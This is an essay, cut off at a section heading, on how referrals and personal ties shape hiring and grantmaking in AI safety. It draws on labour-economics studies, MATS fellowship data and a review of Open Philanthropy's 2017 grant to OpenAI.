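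A bad hire does more harm in a small team, where one person may be a sixth of the staff. The worked example shows why this could favour referred candidates even when their estimated ability is no higher. If a stranger and a referred candidate both have an estimate of 1.5, the chance that their true ability is below 0.5 is 7.9% for the stranger and 1.3% for the referred candidate. The chances that it is above 2.5 are also 7.9% and 1.3%. The referred candidate is the right choice if a failure would do more harm than an exceptional success would do good, and if the employer would find it hard to end the job. Research organizations that hope for a few outstanding results might reasonably prefer the stranger, particularly if they can start with a short contract.

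Employers often cite both speed and the risk of a bad hire, but an employer who fears a bad hire should spend more time checking candidates. Defenders of network hiring sometimes reply that it saves enough time to make up for an occasional disastrous hire. Suppose an open round takes 200 more hours of staff time than a referral, and a failed hire wastes 2,000 hours. The open round then makes up for the extra hours if it lowers the chance of failure by ten percentage points, before counting any gain from finding someone better. Nobody seems to have measured how failure rates differ between the two methods in AI safety.

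Confidentiality is a good reason not to advertise a job when the vacancy itself is secret, for example because the current director doesn't yet know that the board wants a replacement. It is a weaker reason when only the work is secret. Intelligence agencies advertise jobs publicly and vet people before giving them access to anything sensitive, and an AI safety organization that handles unreleased models could do the same. Referrers also have little evidence that a candidate is discreet unless they have seen the candidate keep a secret, and people may be slow to report a leak by a friend.

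### Commitment and cover letters

Many employers want mission alignment, meaning commitment to the organization's goals. A colleague who has known a candidate for years may have seen them turn down better-paid work or keep going when a project became dull, and such things are hard to judge in an interview. This justifies a referral only if commitment affects how well the person would do the job and the referrer has seen it in practice. The case is probably strongest for people who will set an organization's priorities with little oversight, and it is weaker for an accountant. Someone unfamiliar with the field may still serve it well, as the successful outside hire in Linnik and Ismaili's interviews suggests.

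Language models have made written applications less useful to employers. A thoughtful cover letter used to take hours and some knowledge of the organization, so it was modest evidence of effort and understanding. Anyone can now produce a fluent one in minutes. In the worked example, if the error in the employer's evidence about strangers rose from 1 to 2, the share of strangers who passed would fall from 1.7% to about 0.04%. Referred candidates would still pass at 4.7%, because the evidence about them comes from someone who has worked with them.

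This justifies relying more on referrals only if cover letters used to be informative and employers have no other way to assess candidates. Employers may be able to use a conversation, published work that the candidate can explain in detail, or a supervised task instead. Written references are as easy to generate as cover letters, so referrals have an advantage only when the employer can question the referrer directly. Even if applications were more informative, employers might still rely on referrals. In *Information channels in labor markets*, Casella and Hanaki modelled a labour market in which workers can pay to signal that they are highly productive, and found that employers' reliance on networks was remarkably resilient.

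### Montgomery's model

In the worked example, the referrer has useful knowledge about the candidate. A referral can also be informative when the referrer supplies only a name. *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (Montgomery, 1991) shows this with a simple model in which employers can't observe a stranger's ability before hiring but know how able their current workers are. Workers tend to know people of similar ability, an instance of homophily, so an employer with a good worker does well to hire that worker's acquaintance, while an employer with a poor worker does better on the open market.

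Referral hiring can lower the pay offered to other job seekers even when no employer behaves unfairly. Suppose there are 100 job seekers, half of them highly able. Good employees recommend 20 of the 100, and because people tend to know others like themselves, 14 of the 20 are highly able. Of the remaining 80, 36 are highly able, or 45%. Employers who advertise now face a slightly worse pool and will tend to offer lower pay, which gives able people another reason to look for a job through friends.

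The model requires employers to know which of their staff are good and to ask those people for referrals. There is some evidence that firms do this. In *Social Networks, Employee Selection and Labor Market Outcomes*, Hensvik and Nordström Skans (2012) combined employment records with cognitive and non-cognitive test scores to study firms that recruited former coworkers of their staff. Employees with high aptitude were more likely to have worked with a new recruit before. Research organizations that hire their staff's past collaborators are recruiting in a similar way.

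Friends must also be similar in the qualities the employer is looking for. If friends in AI safety are alike mainly in what they have read and what they worry about, a brilliant researcher's housemate could share the researcher's opinions but be much less talented.

### How referred workers perform

Most studies compare referred and non-referred workers who have already been hired, which can hide much of the information in a referral. In the worked example, strangers who are hired have an average ability of 1.75, and referred candidates who are hired have an average of 1.87. The gap is small, even though the reference is far more accurate than the interview, because the employer applies the same hiring standard to both groups.

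Burks and colleagues (2015) examined personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. The main result, as Pallais and Sands (2016) summarize it in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, was that referred workers performed much like others on most measures but were less likely to leave (10% to 11% less likely in the eight call-centre and trucking firms). Referred truckers had fewer accidents, and referred workers in high technology produced more patents. The patent result is the closest to research work, but it seems to come from a single firm.

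Brown and colleagues analysed records covering a wider range of jobs within one company. Among candidates who reached an interview, those with a referral were 14 percentage points more likely to get an offer than those from internet job boards. Referred hires started on salaries about 2.1% higher than other hires, but the difference disappeared by the third year, and from the fifth year the other workers earned more. This fits the idea that a referral gives the employer early information, which loses its value once the employer can see everyone's work. Referred hires were about 15% less likely to leave at any given point, though the estimate is imprecise. They were promoted at about the same rate as others.

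The pattern was different for senior staff. A referral was associated with a larger increase in the chance of an offer for executives than for mid-level staff, but referred executives had starting salaries about 4.5% lower than other executives and, if anything, stayed for less time. These results are tentative because the company had few referred executives, but they are a reason not to assume that findings about support staff apply to a research director.

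Pallais and Sands did the hiring themselves so that other employers' choices would not affect their results. In 2013 they hired low-wage workers in the Philippines through oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, and asked them to recommend others. They then invited the recommended people and a random sample of other workers to apply, and hired every applicant who asked for no more than $3 an hour. The new workers had to answer questions about a flight-booking website on six days over 12 days. Referred workers submitted answers on about 76% of those six days, and non-referred workers on about 63%.

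Fear of embarrassing a friend does not seem to explain why the referred workers did better. The researchers sent some referrers daily reports on the people they had recommended and implied that the results could affect the referrer's promotion. They assured the other referred workers that their referrers would never see their results. The reports made no significant difference. Four months later, a firm with a different name and no connection to the referrers offered the same workers a new job. Referred workers again did better, submitting work on 76% of days, 11 percentage points more than the others. Differences in their résumés did not explain the gap.

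In another experiment, pairs of workers wrote slogans for public service announcements. Each partner had a different requirement, such as a three-word limit, so they had to talk to each other to meet both. Referred workers did substantially better when paired with their own referrer than with someone else's. Knowing a coworker can therefore improve the work itself, as well as helping the employer choose whom to hire.

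*What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019) reports a 13-month trial of a referral programme across all 238 stores of a European grocery chain. The researchers randomly assigned stores to have no programme, a programme without a bonus, or one that paid the referrer €50, €90 or €120. Only 85 referred people joined. They were 45% less likely to leave in a given month than similar colleagues, but the difference was 85% in the €50 stores and only 35% in the €120 stores. Larger bonuses seem to have persuaded employees to recommend people they would not otherwise have recommended.

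The programme reduced staff turnover by about 15% overall, far more than 85 referred hires could account for. Most of the gain came from non-referred workers, who stayed longer even in stores where nobody made a referral. Surveys suggested that employees felt respected when the company asked for their help with hiring. An employer that looked only at how long its referred hires stayed would have credited them with a benefit that came mainly from asking employees to help.

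### What carries over to small research organizations

The finding about teamwork is probably the most transferable. Small research groups depend on people who can divide a problem, exchange partial results and tell each other when something is wrong, and past collaborators have already shown that they can do this together. The benefit lasts only while they work together, so an employer wouldn't get it by hiring a former collaborator of someone who is on another team or about to leave.

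Referrals in AI safety hiring also seem likely to contain information missing from a résumé. Pallais and Sands measured whether people did a simple task reliably. Reliability matters in research too, but a referrer who knows that a friend always meets deadlines may not know whether the friend can choose a good research question.

Lower turnover is probably worth less in AI safety than at the grocery chain, where about 60% of workers left each year and replacing them was a constant expense. Someone who moves between AI safety organizations keeps their skills, so the first employer's loss may be little or no loss to the field. Long tenure can even be a bad sign if people stay because their friends work there. *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries* (Hoffman, 2017) summarizes the wider literature cautiously, listing lower turnover among the possible benefits of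 referrals but qualifying higher productivity with "possibly".

The results on bonuses may apply even where employers don't pay them. Someone who gets a friend a job gains the friend's gratitude, and the friend may move to the same city. These rewards could lower the standard that a referrer applies in much the same way as a €120 bonus.

### The managers' case and its weak points

Hiring managers in the field argue that people they know give them more reliable information about candidates. In a small community, referees expect to deal with the employer again, which gives them a reason to be honest. A manager who has worked with a referee also knows whether "very good" is high praise from that person or routine politeness. The people who know most about a candidate often like them or stand to gain from their success, so ignoring everyone with a conflict of interest would mean losing the best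 information. On this view, managers should ask such people but give their opinions less weight. A mediocre hire also hurts a new organization more than a large company.

Much of this is reasonable, and the experiments give some evidence that it isn't simple favouritism. Among the workers Pallais and Sands hired through referrals, those recommended by close friends tended to look worse on paper than those whose referrers knew them less well, but they performed at least as well. However, the researchers didn't pay for recommendations, so these referrers had little to gain from making them. The referrer's own performance also mattered a great deal. People recommended by the worst-performing fifth of referrers did worse than workers with no referral.

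Discounting a friend's praise is also hard. Suppose referrers unintentionally rate friends half a standard deviation too high, a bias smaller than most people could detect in themselves, and the employer doesn't notice. In the worked example, the share of referred candidates who pass rises from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the average ability of those hired falls from 1.87 to 1.53, which is below the 1.75 average for strangers who passed.

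Asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Averaging two independent references, each with an error of 0.5, reduces the error to about 0.35. If both referees belong to the employer's circle and admire the same kind of argument, their errors will overlap and the second reference may add almost nothing, though the employer will still feel more confident. An outsider who thinks the circle's favourite research programme is mistaken would look weak to the employer and both referees, even if the outsider is right.

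Referees may also confuse being likeable with being good at the work. The slogan experiment suggests that the two overlap in a small team, so likeability has some relevance to hiring. But some AI safety jobs consist largely of giving people unwelcome news, such as telling a company that its model failed a test. If former colleagues found a candidate tiresome for raising objections, they might be describing a strength for such a job.

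Even when referrals are informative and nobody cheats, they can help the employer only slightly while greatly reducing other applicants' chances of being hired. Pallais and Sands used their data to simulate an employer that hires the half of applicants it expects to be most reliable. When the employer saw only résumés, it hired 39% of the non-referred applicants, and its recruits submitted work on 78.5% of days. When it also knew who had a referral, it hired just 9% of the non-referred applicants, and the submission rate rose by 0.6 percentage points, to 79.1%.

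## Whom do referrals leave out, and does the pattern perpetuate itself?

Referrals leave out able people whom nobody on the staff knows. Since people mostly know others like themselves, the people left out will often differ from the staff in gender, home city, class, age or profession. Whether hiring through referrals makes a mostly male field more male depends on how often men and women recommend each other, which nobody seems to have measured in AI safety. The best figures from the field come from a fellowship, where women who apply do about as well as men.

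### Homophily needs a baseline

Homophily is the tendency to know and recommend people like oneself more often than their share of the available people would explain. If 70% of those who could do a job are men, then men who recommend men 70% of the time show no homophily, because choosing at random would give the same result. Women who recommend women half the time show considerable homophily, since women are only 30% of the pool.

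Estimates of whom referrals leave out depend on who is counted as available. An employer's current staff are a poor baseline because they can make referrals look more representative than they are. If a 90% male team recommends nine men for every woman, its referrals match its staff but may still miss most of the qualified women. The people who answer a public advertisement are a better baseline, though some suitable people never see the advertisement.

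Location may matter more than gender, which gets most of the attention partly because it is easy to count. The field is concentrated in a few cities, so an engineer in Nairobi can read the same papers as everyone else but won't hear about vacancies at social events. Class matters partly because of location, since spending an unpaid month in Berkeley to meet people takes savings. In effective altruism's 2024 survey, nearly 30% of respondents who named a university had attended one of the 25 highest-ranked in the world.

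The median age in that survey was 31. A 50-year-old who has investigated hospital accidents for decades might be very good at investigating AI failures, but most of their former colleagues work in hospitals. A group with nobody on the staff is at the greatest disadvantage, because only people outside the group can recommend its members.

### If three in four people refer their own gender

*The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a pseudonymous 2026 essay by a designer of AI products, considers how referral-based selection affects a movement that is already 70% male if three out of four people refer candidates of their own gender. The author guesses that it produces "a closed loop of mostly men". The essay cites no source for the three-in-four figure, which implies that referrals would make the movement less male. If men and women refer at the same rate, 60% of the candidates referred would be men.

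Suppose 70 men and 30 women on a staff each recommend one person, and 75% of each group's recommendations go to people of their own gender. The men recommend 52.5 men and 17.5 women, and the women recommend 22.5 women and 7.5 men. In total, 60 of the 100 people recommended are men, compared with 70 of the 100 staff. If the people recommended replaced the staff and behaved the same way, the next round of recommendations would be 55% male, the one after that 52.5%, and so on towards 50%.

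This happens because recommending one's own gender 75% of the time is a slight bias for men in a 70% male field and a large one for women. If men instead recommend men 85% of the time and women recommend women 50% of the time, the 70 men recommend 59.5 men and the 30 women recommend 15 men. Men then get 74.5% of the recommendations, and their share tends towards 77% over repeated rounds.

More generally, let *m* be men's share of the staff, *a* the share of men's referrals that go to men, and *b* the share of women's referrals that go to women. The share of all referrals that go to men is *am* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*). If every hire comes through a referral and *a* and *b* stay fixed, men's share of the staff moves towards (1 − *b*) / [(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)].

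| Men refer men | Women refer women | Male share of referrals in a 70% male field | Long-run male share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 85% | 50% | 74.5% | 77% |

A field that hires through referrals becomes more male only if its women recommend more men than its men recommend women. A single figure for how often people refer their own gender isn't enough to tell whether this is happening, because it averages the rates for women and men, which may be very different.

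Open hiring also weakens the effect. If 40% of hires came through referrals that were 74.5% male, and the other 60% came from an open pool that was 67% male, a field that was 70% male would stay about 70% male.

### The recruitment experiment in Malawi

In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018) measured both rates during a real recruitment drive. In 2011 the Malawi office of Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, put up flyers for jobs as survey interviewers. It tested 816 applicants and offered each a fee for recommending a friend or relative. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to recommend a man, a woman, or a person of either sex.

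Women made up 38% of the applicants but only 30% of the people recommended by applicants who had a free choice. This gap came almost entirely from men, who recommended women 23% of the time. Women recommended other women 43% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from women's share of the applicants.

The men did know suitable women. Men who had to recommend a woman found someone as often as men who had to recommend a man, and the women they found were about as likely to pass the employer's tests. How the men were paid made little difference to whom they chose. Men with a free choice picked women 23% of the time when they earned a flat fee and 21% of the time when they earned more if their candidate qualified.

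Rewarding people for referring better candidates may make hiring less fair. When the fee depended on performance, men who had to recommend a man found much better candidates, but men who had to recommend a woman did not. Perhaps they could judge men's abilities more accurately. Beaman and colleagues warn that larger bonuses might lead men to recommend even more men.

Asking only the women for names would not have solved the problem. About 43% of the people women recommended qualified, compared with 53% of the people men recommended, though this gap could be due to chance.

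About 64% of the free-choice recommendations went to someone of the same gender, but the rate was 77% for men and 43% for women. In the worked example, these two rates give a male share of 71%, both immediately and in the long run. So the behaviour that lowered women's share by eight percentage points in Malawi would help keep a field that was already 70% male at about that level.

These rates may not carry over to AI safety organizations. The recommendations came from job applicants, not employees, and an applicant might hesitate to name a strong rival, although the researchers found no sign that stressing the competition led people to name weaker candidates. Men in a mostly male field may also know fewer suitable women. The tendency of men to pass over women they knew and could have recommended seems more likely to carry over. An employer could easily test for it by asking each member of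 staff to recommend one man and one woman.

There is other evidence that referrers' habits matter. In *Missing links*, Rubineau and Fernandez conclude that referrers can segregate jobs even more than homophily alone would, or can cancel most of the segregating effect. In their related model in *Tipping points* (2015), recruitment through networks can make a workforce more or less segregated.

Networks sometimes mix men and women across workplaces by accident. People who change jobs tend to draw former colleagues after them, so a woman who leaves a mostly male workplace for a mostly female one is likely to bring men to it. The sociologist Peter Hedström and two co-authors call this the Trojan-horse mechanism (Linköping University, 2021). It can even out the differences between workplaces, but it does little to balance a field in which nearly every workplace is mostly male, because the colleagues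 who follow a woman to a new job will be mostly men.

### A model of referrals across generations

The arithmetic above assumes that employers hire everyone their staff recommend. Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson let employers reject referrals in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (2020; published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2026). Their model has two groups, blues and greens, with the same distribution of ability. Each employer has one retiring worker, who recommends one person from the next generation. The employer learns how productive that person would be and hires them if they would be more productive than the average person in the open pool. Otherwise, it can hire someone at random from the pool.

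As in Montgomery's model, the open pool is below average in quality, here because it includes people other employers have already rejected. This makes employers more eager to hire through referrals, and it harms people in the pool who never had a referral and are no worse than anyone else.

If blues begin with more than their share of the jobs and the pattern of referrals doesn't favour greens, blues will have higher employment and better pay in every later generation, even though no employer prefers them. Workers with two or more referrals earn more because employers compete for them. If people refer only their own group, total output also falls, because a second referral for a blue worker is wasted while an able green worker gets none.

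The gap eventually closes if referrals are balanced, meaning that each group would get its proportionate share of referrals once it had its proportionate share of the jobs. The worked example has the same condition, since each gender must recommend as many people of the other gender as the other recommends from it. Closing the gap could take a long time, since Bolte and colleagues count in generations of workers.

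The gap can become permanent if people must pay for training before they know whether anyone will refer them. Greens expect fewer referrals, and so a lower return on training. Fewer of them train and get jobs, which leaves fewer people to refer the next generation of greens. In one numerical example, the gap disappears when training costs 1% of what a highly productive worker produces, but persists when it costs 7.5%. Someone deciding whether to spend six unpaid months learning about AI safety faces a similar choice, and might sensibly decide against it if they know nobody who could vouch for them.

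In the model, employed blues are also more productive on average than employed greens, because more of them were hired after an employer had learned how good they were. A manager who judged the two groups' ability by their employed members would therefore underrate greens.

A one-off change in hiring can have lasting benefits. In another example, raising greens' employment from 30% to 40% in a single generation increases it in every later one. It also raises later output, although it lowers output somewhat in the first generation. Larger changes can backfire for a while under particular conditions. Employers would do better still if they could see which applicants had never been referred, because they could then choose them over people whom others had rejected. These results are theoretical, use no data from a real labour market, and assume that referrals reveal a candidate's productivity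 exactly.

### What the figures from AI safety show

*The Cost of a Closed Loop* describes how its author got into work on AI and animal welfare through a hackathon and then a fellowship, and was mostly rejected after that. The author says one organization turned them down three times in nine months, used a product of theirs in its fundraising material, and then asked them to volunteer as a graphic designer. Another programme reversed its rejection after the author asked for feedback. Meanwhile, the author saw the same people appear "first as fellows, then facilitators, then founders".

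The author names neither themselves nor the organizations, so outsiders can't check the account and the organizations can't reply. Repeated rejection is also common in programmes with many applicants per place. The fundraising episode, if it happened as described, is harder to explain away, because an organization that thought the author's product good enough to show funders already had direct evidence of the author's ability and shouldn't have needed a reference.

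The essay also gives two staff counts. One AI safety organization listed 31 technical employees and another listed 12 fellows, and each group included two women. If the 31 employees had been drawn at random from a pool that was 31% female, the chance of finding two women or fewer would be about 0.1%. With a pool that was 15% female, it would be about 14%. The author doesn't know who applied, so the count can't show whether the employer lost women during selection or had few to choose from. The count of fellows is unremarkable, since a group of 12 would include two women or fewer nearly a quarter of the time even with a 31% female pool. The author also reported the counts because they were striking, and neither shows whether anyone got in through a referral.

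The complaint that the same people keep getting selected has some support. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a review of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, found that over 10% went on to another fellowship. These repeat fellows take places that could go to newcomers, but most fellows didn't do a second fellowship.

Better evidence on gender comes from the MATS fellowship. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four rounds of applications, the latest for summer 2026, and counts the applicants who passed the mentors' bar:

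| MATS cohort | Women among applicants | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 9 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Across the four rounds combined, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed. With 989 women and 2,376 men, the true difference could plausibly be about two percentage points in either direction, so women could face a moderate disadvantage, but probably not a large one. In the summer 2026 round, MATS replaced separate reviews by each mentor's team with a central, partly blinded process, and the gap between men and women changed little.

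The data are incomplete. Only 1,373 of about 2,200 applicants in the latest round had a recorded gender, and for cohorts 7 and 8 MATS had to use a substitute measure of who passed. The figures on race are even less reliable, because some groups are tiny and many applicants in cohort 9 have no recorded race. The analysis doesn't cover applicants' location or class background. It also concerns a fellowship with a formal application, where one would expect referrals to matter least.

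Contacts may still help in such a process. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors' teams ranked 19.6% of summer 2026 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization, and 7.2% of the others. People with such a referee were 11% of applicants and about 26% of those ranked. Much of the gap probably reflects experience, since people who have worked at a safety organization are likely both to have a referee there and to be good at the work. Some of it may also reflect missing data, because applicants whom MATS rejected early often had no references on file. Among applicants who reached the final stage in the largest research track, having such a referee only weakly predicted who got ranked.

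It is doubtful that having such a referee predicts later performance. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows in the previous cohort with a referee at a safety organization got slightly higher ratings from their mentors, 7.65 against 7.31. But for the 59 fellows with full data, knowing about the referee did not improve on predictions from the reviewers' scores. MATS (2026) nonetheless recommended pointing these referees out to the people who make the final choice. If the scores already reflect this information, pointing it out risks counting it twice and disadvantaging skilled applicants who don't know such a referee.

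Men also dominate outside the safety field. Fortune (2025) reported that women held 15% of board seats at 140 of California's best-funded private AI companies, and that more than 40% of the boards had no women. Directors are a different group from research staff, so the comparison is rough.

### Shared teachers and shared mistakes

Referrals can also narrow the range of opinion in an organization. Colleagues may then make the same errors in everyday decisions, just as overlapping errors make a second reference less useful. Suppose five colleagues each have a 20% chance of misjudging a research proposal, and they go with the majority. If their errors are independent, the group will be wrong about 6% of the time. If half the time all five repeat one judgement they absorbed from the same teachers and friends, the group will be wrong about 13% of the time.

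One possible example in Transformer's feature article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of an AI model compute. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in this research "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field, complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

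Research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, is another example. A group of researchers compared it to the ape language studies of 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from one tight-knit community had written most of the scheming papers. These critics take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, one of the main funders of the field it criticizes.

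People in the field have reasonable explanations for favoring people they know and for publishing outside peer review. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told the magazine that vetting is "just so much easier" with someone you already know. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT, while LessWrong offers quick, detailed criticism.

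These are good reasons not to wait for a journal, but weaker reasons to ask only friends, since a researcher could send a draft to a sceptical outsider and have comments within a week. The academic David Krueger has reported that researchers outside universities say they also don't publish in the usual venues because everyone they want to talk to already works with them. That is convenient, but it can leave a group with nobody to point out its mistakes.

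People may agree because the evidence is good, so agreement isn't always a sign of groupthink. Ideas that began in the network can also lose favour there. For example, Google DeepMind said around the time of the article that it was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. Hiring more women would not by itself fix the problem if they had the same supervisors and read the same blogs as the men.

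Formal applications can also narrow the range of opinion. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the summer 2026 application scored candidates from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering. This probably removes people who haven't thought about the subject, but it also gives a low score to someone who has thought about it for years and disagrees. *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which advisors select mentors, who select fellows. This lets MATS support research that its own staff couldn't assess, but research that no advisor respects has little chance of getting a mentor.

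### Will growth correct it, or is it the applicant pool?

Some people expect the problem to shrink as the field grows, and there is some support for this in MATS's data. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 878 for cohort 7 to 2,210 for cohort 10, while women's share rose from 24% to 31%. These figures don't show whether MATS did something to attract more women or the supply of interested people changed.

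However, growth only moves a field's make-up towards that of its newcomers. If a field of 1,000 people is 25% female and doubles in size, with women making up 31% of the newcomers, it ends up 28% female. If the newcomers all arrive through referrals at the Malawi rates, a 70% male field can grow tenfold and remain about 70% male. In effective altruism's surveys, the share of men fell from 76% in 2014 to 68% in 2018, then hardly changed, and was 69% in 2024. These surveys cover the movement, not AI safety staff, but they don't suggest that the gender gap will close with time alone.

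The other common view is that employers choose fairly from an unbalanced pool of applicants. For MATS, this seems roughly right on gender, since most of the imbalance among successful applicants already existed among all applicants. If 70% of an employer's applicants are men and it hires 70% men, that imbalance is not grounds for blaming its use of referrals.

But referrals may also have shaped the applicant pool. People apply for jobs they hear about, often because someone encouraged them. In the model by Bolte and colleagues, people who expect no referral may not train at all, so comparing applicants' success rates would miss them. Small early advantages may also accumulate. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that alumni most often credited the fellowship with giving them connections and a stronger résumé, rather than with direct skill development. Only 123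 people answered that survey, and they chose to take part. If they are typical, people who get a fellowship also gain contacts that help them get their next position.

A lack of contacts may not be women's main obstacle. Women in the 2024 survey gave more weight to personal contact, which could mean that contacts serve women well or that women without them stay away. The survey covered only people who joined, so its results fit either explanation.

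Employers could separate the explanations by keeping better records. For each vacancy, they would record how every applicant heard of it, who recommended whom, how each person did on the same anonymous test, and who got the job. If the pool is the whole explanation, women should be as common among referred applicants as among the rest, and people with equal test scores should have equal chances. If referrals exclude women directly, women will be less common among referred applicants, and referred applicants will be hired more often than others with the same scores. An employer could also test whether referrals narrow the pool by randomly choosing which jobs to advertise widely and which to advertise only through its staff, then comparing who applies.

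The same records could also be used to study differences by place, age and profession, which may matter more and which hardly anyone tracks. Reliably detecting a gap as large as the one in Malawi (30% against 38%) would take about 550 referred applicants and 550 others, so several small employers would have to pool their data.

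## How have grants been made between people with personal ties?

AI safety funders have often made grants to people their staff already knew, and some have said they expected to. The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. At the time, Open Philanthropy's executive director shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. These ties created a conflict of interest, and the public record doesn't show how Open Philanthropy dealt with it. People still disagree about whether the grant did any good.

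### Where a tie can enter

A researcher might want $60,000 to spend a year testing AI models for deception. Someone at a funder first has to hear about the idea, through an application form, at a conference or over dinner. A grant investigator then reads the plan, talks to the researcher and perhaps to referees, and recommends a sum. A committee, director or donor approves it. If the researcher asks for more money a year later, someone has to judge how the first year went.

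A personal tie can help at each of these stages. A grantmaker's friend may learn that the fund would welcome an application, while a stranger with the same idea never thinks of applying. The investigator may know from experience that the friend works hard, which is useful, but may also want the friend to succeed. A friend who knows what other grantees receive might ask for $90,000, when a stranger would ask for $40,000 for fear of seeming greedy. At renewal, refusing would cost the friend an income and mean admitting that the first grant was a mistake.

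Ties can hurt applicants too, since a grantmaker may have quarrelled with someone or may demand more of a friend to avoid seeming biased.

A second person's approval is a safeguard only if that person knows something the investigator doesn't. Open Philanthropy formally recommended grants to its donors, but Moskovitz, its main donor along with Tuna, wrote on the EA Forum that he disliked being responsible for such decisions and largely deferred to the organization's staff. This is sensible for a busy donor, but it means that a donor's approval may add little if staff members have a conflict.

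### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a general support grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was still a nonprofit and little more than a year old. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

Two sentences near the end of the announcement disclose the personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, which received the grant, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which made it. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

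Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and said the case for the grant depended on it. It wanted to work closely with one of the few organizations that were trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and were advancing the field, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best. A close relationship with OpenAI could give safety research more legitimacy, teach Open Philanthropy about the field and help it get to know leading researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage both research on making AI systems pursue intended goals and analysis of future policy problems.

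Open Philanthropy also explained in the announcement why the grant was so much larger than others in the area. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organizations that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It didn't like to provide too much of any one organization's budget, but it was comfortable with the amount because OpenAI had other sources of money.

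OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a broader grant and a partnership. Its staff then visited OpenAI's office and talked to OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs, safety organizations and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

Open Philanthropy's view that OpenAI was one of the two best candidates rested "in large part" on its technical advisers' opinions, but the announcement doesn't say whether these advisers included Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI. If they did, the two helped to assess their own employer. They may also have been the best-informed people available, and Open Philanthropy could have asked them for facts about OpenAI while relying on others to judge it.

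The announcement also doesn't mention recusal, meaning withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest. It doesn't name the grant investigator or state whether Karnofsky took part in the final decision, or who would have decided in his place. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, has its own page on the grant, which describes it as Open Philanthropy's award. Someone may have withdrawn, but readers can't tell from the announcement who made the decision, which matters because the director lived with two of the grantee's researchers.

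The renewal plan had a similar weakness. Open Philanthropy intended to review the grant informally each year and in more depth after three years, and one of its main questions was whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. Karnofsky would have known more about this than anyone else at Open Philanthropy, but would also have been judging their own work on the board.

### Did the ties compromise the decision?

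Critics can object to the grant without accusing anyone of dishonesty, because people can sincerely believe that a grant is right and still be influenced by living with those who would benefit from it, especially when the arguments are finely balanced. The case for this grant depended on hard judgements about the future of AI and the character of OpenAI's leaders. Open Philanthropy thought those leaders were "highly value-aligned with us", and that opinion would be hard to separate from one's opinion of one's housemates.

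The announcement presents some of the ties as an advantage. Its reasons for expecting the partnership to work include that both organizations were in San Francisco and that their staff already had informal relationships. This is plausible, since a director with friends on the staff will probably hear about problems sooner than one who only attends board meetings. However, friends may also find it harder to confront each other, and a board member's job includes confronting the organization's leaders when necessary.

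The usual defence of the grant is that influence over OpenAI was a good enough reason to make it. An organization worried about dangerous AI would have wanted the chance to put someone on the board of a leading lab, whoever Karnofsky lived with. This shows that favouritism isn't the only possible explanation for the grant, but not that people without such ties would have valued the influence as highly or paid as much for it.

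Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, criticized the grant for a different reason. Donors had pledged about $1 billion to OpenAI, so the $30 million grant was only about 3% of its expected funds. Hoffman argued that OpenAI must therefore have wanted Open Philanthropy's public support rather than the money. By Hoffman's count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and later donors might take it as a sign that experts trusted OpenAI.

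One commenter replied that the $1 billion was only a pledge, so $30 million might have been a much larger share of the cash OpenAI could spend. Hoffman answered that this would make the grant worse, because it would help expand an organization that Hoffman thought was increasing the risk. Another commenter, who disclosed a friendship with the person most closely linking the two organizations, suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat so it could refuse other groups. Hoffman preferred to judge the grant by the reasons Open Philanthropy had given. This seems fair, though a funder can have good reasons that it doesn't publish.

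### The conflict, its handling and the result

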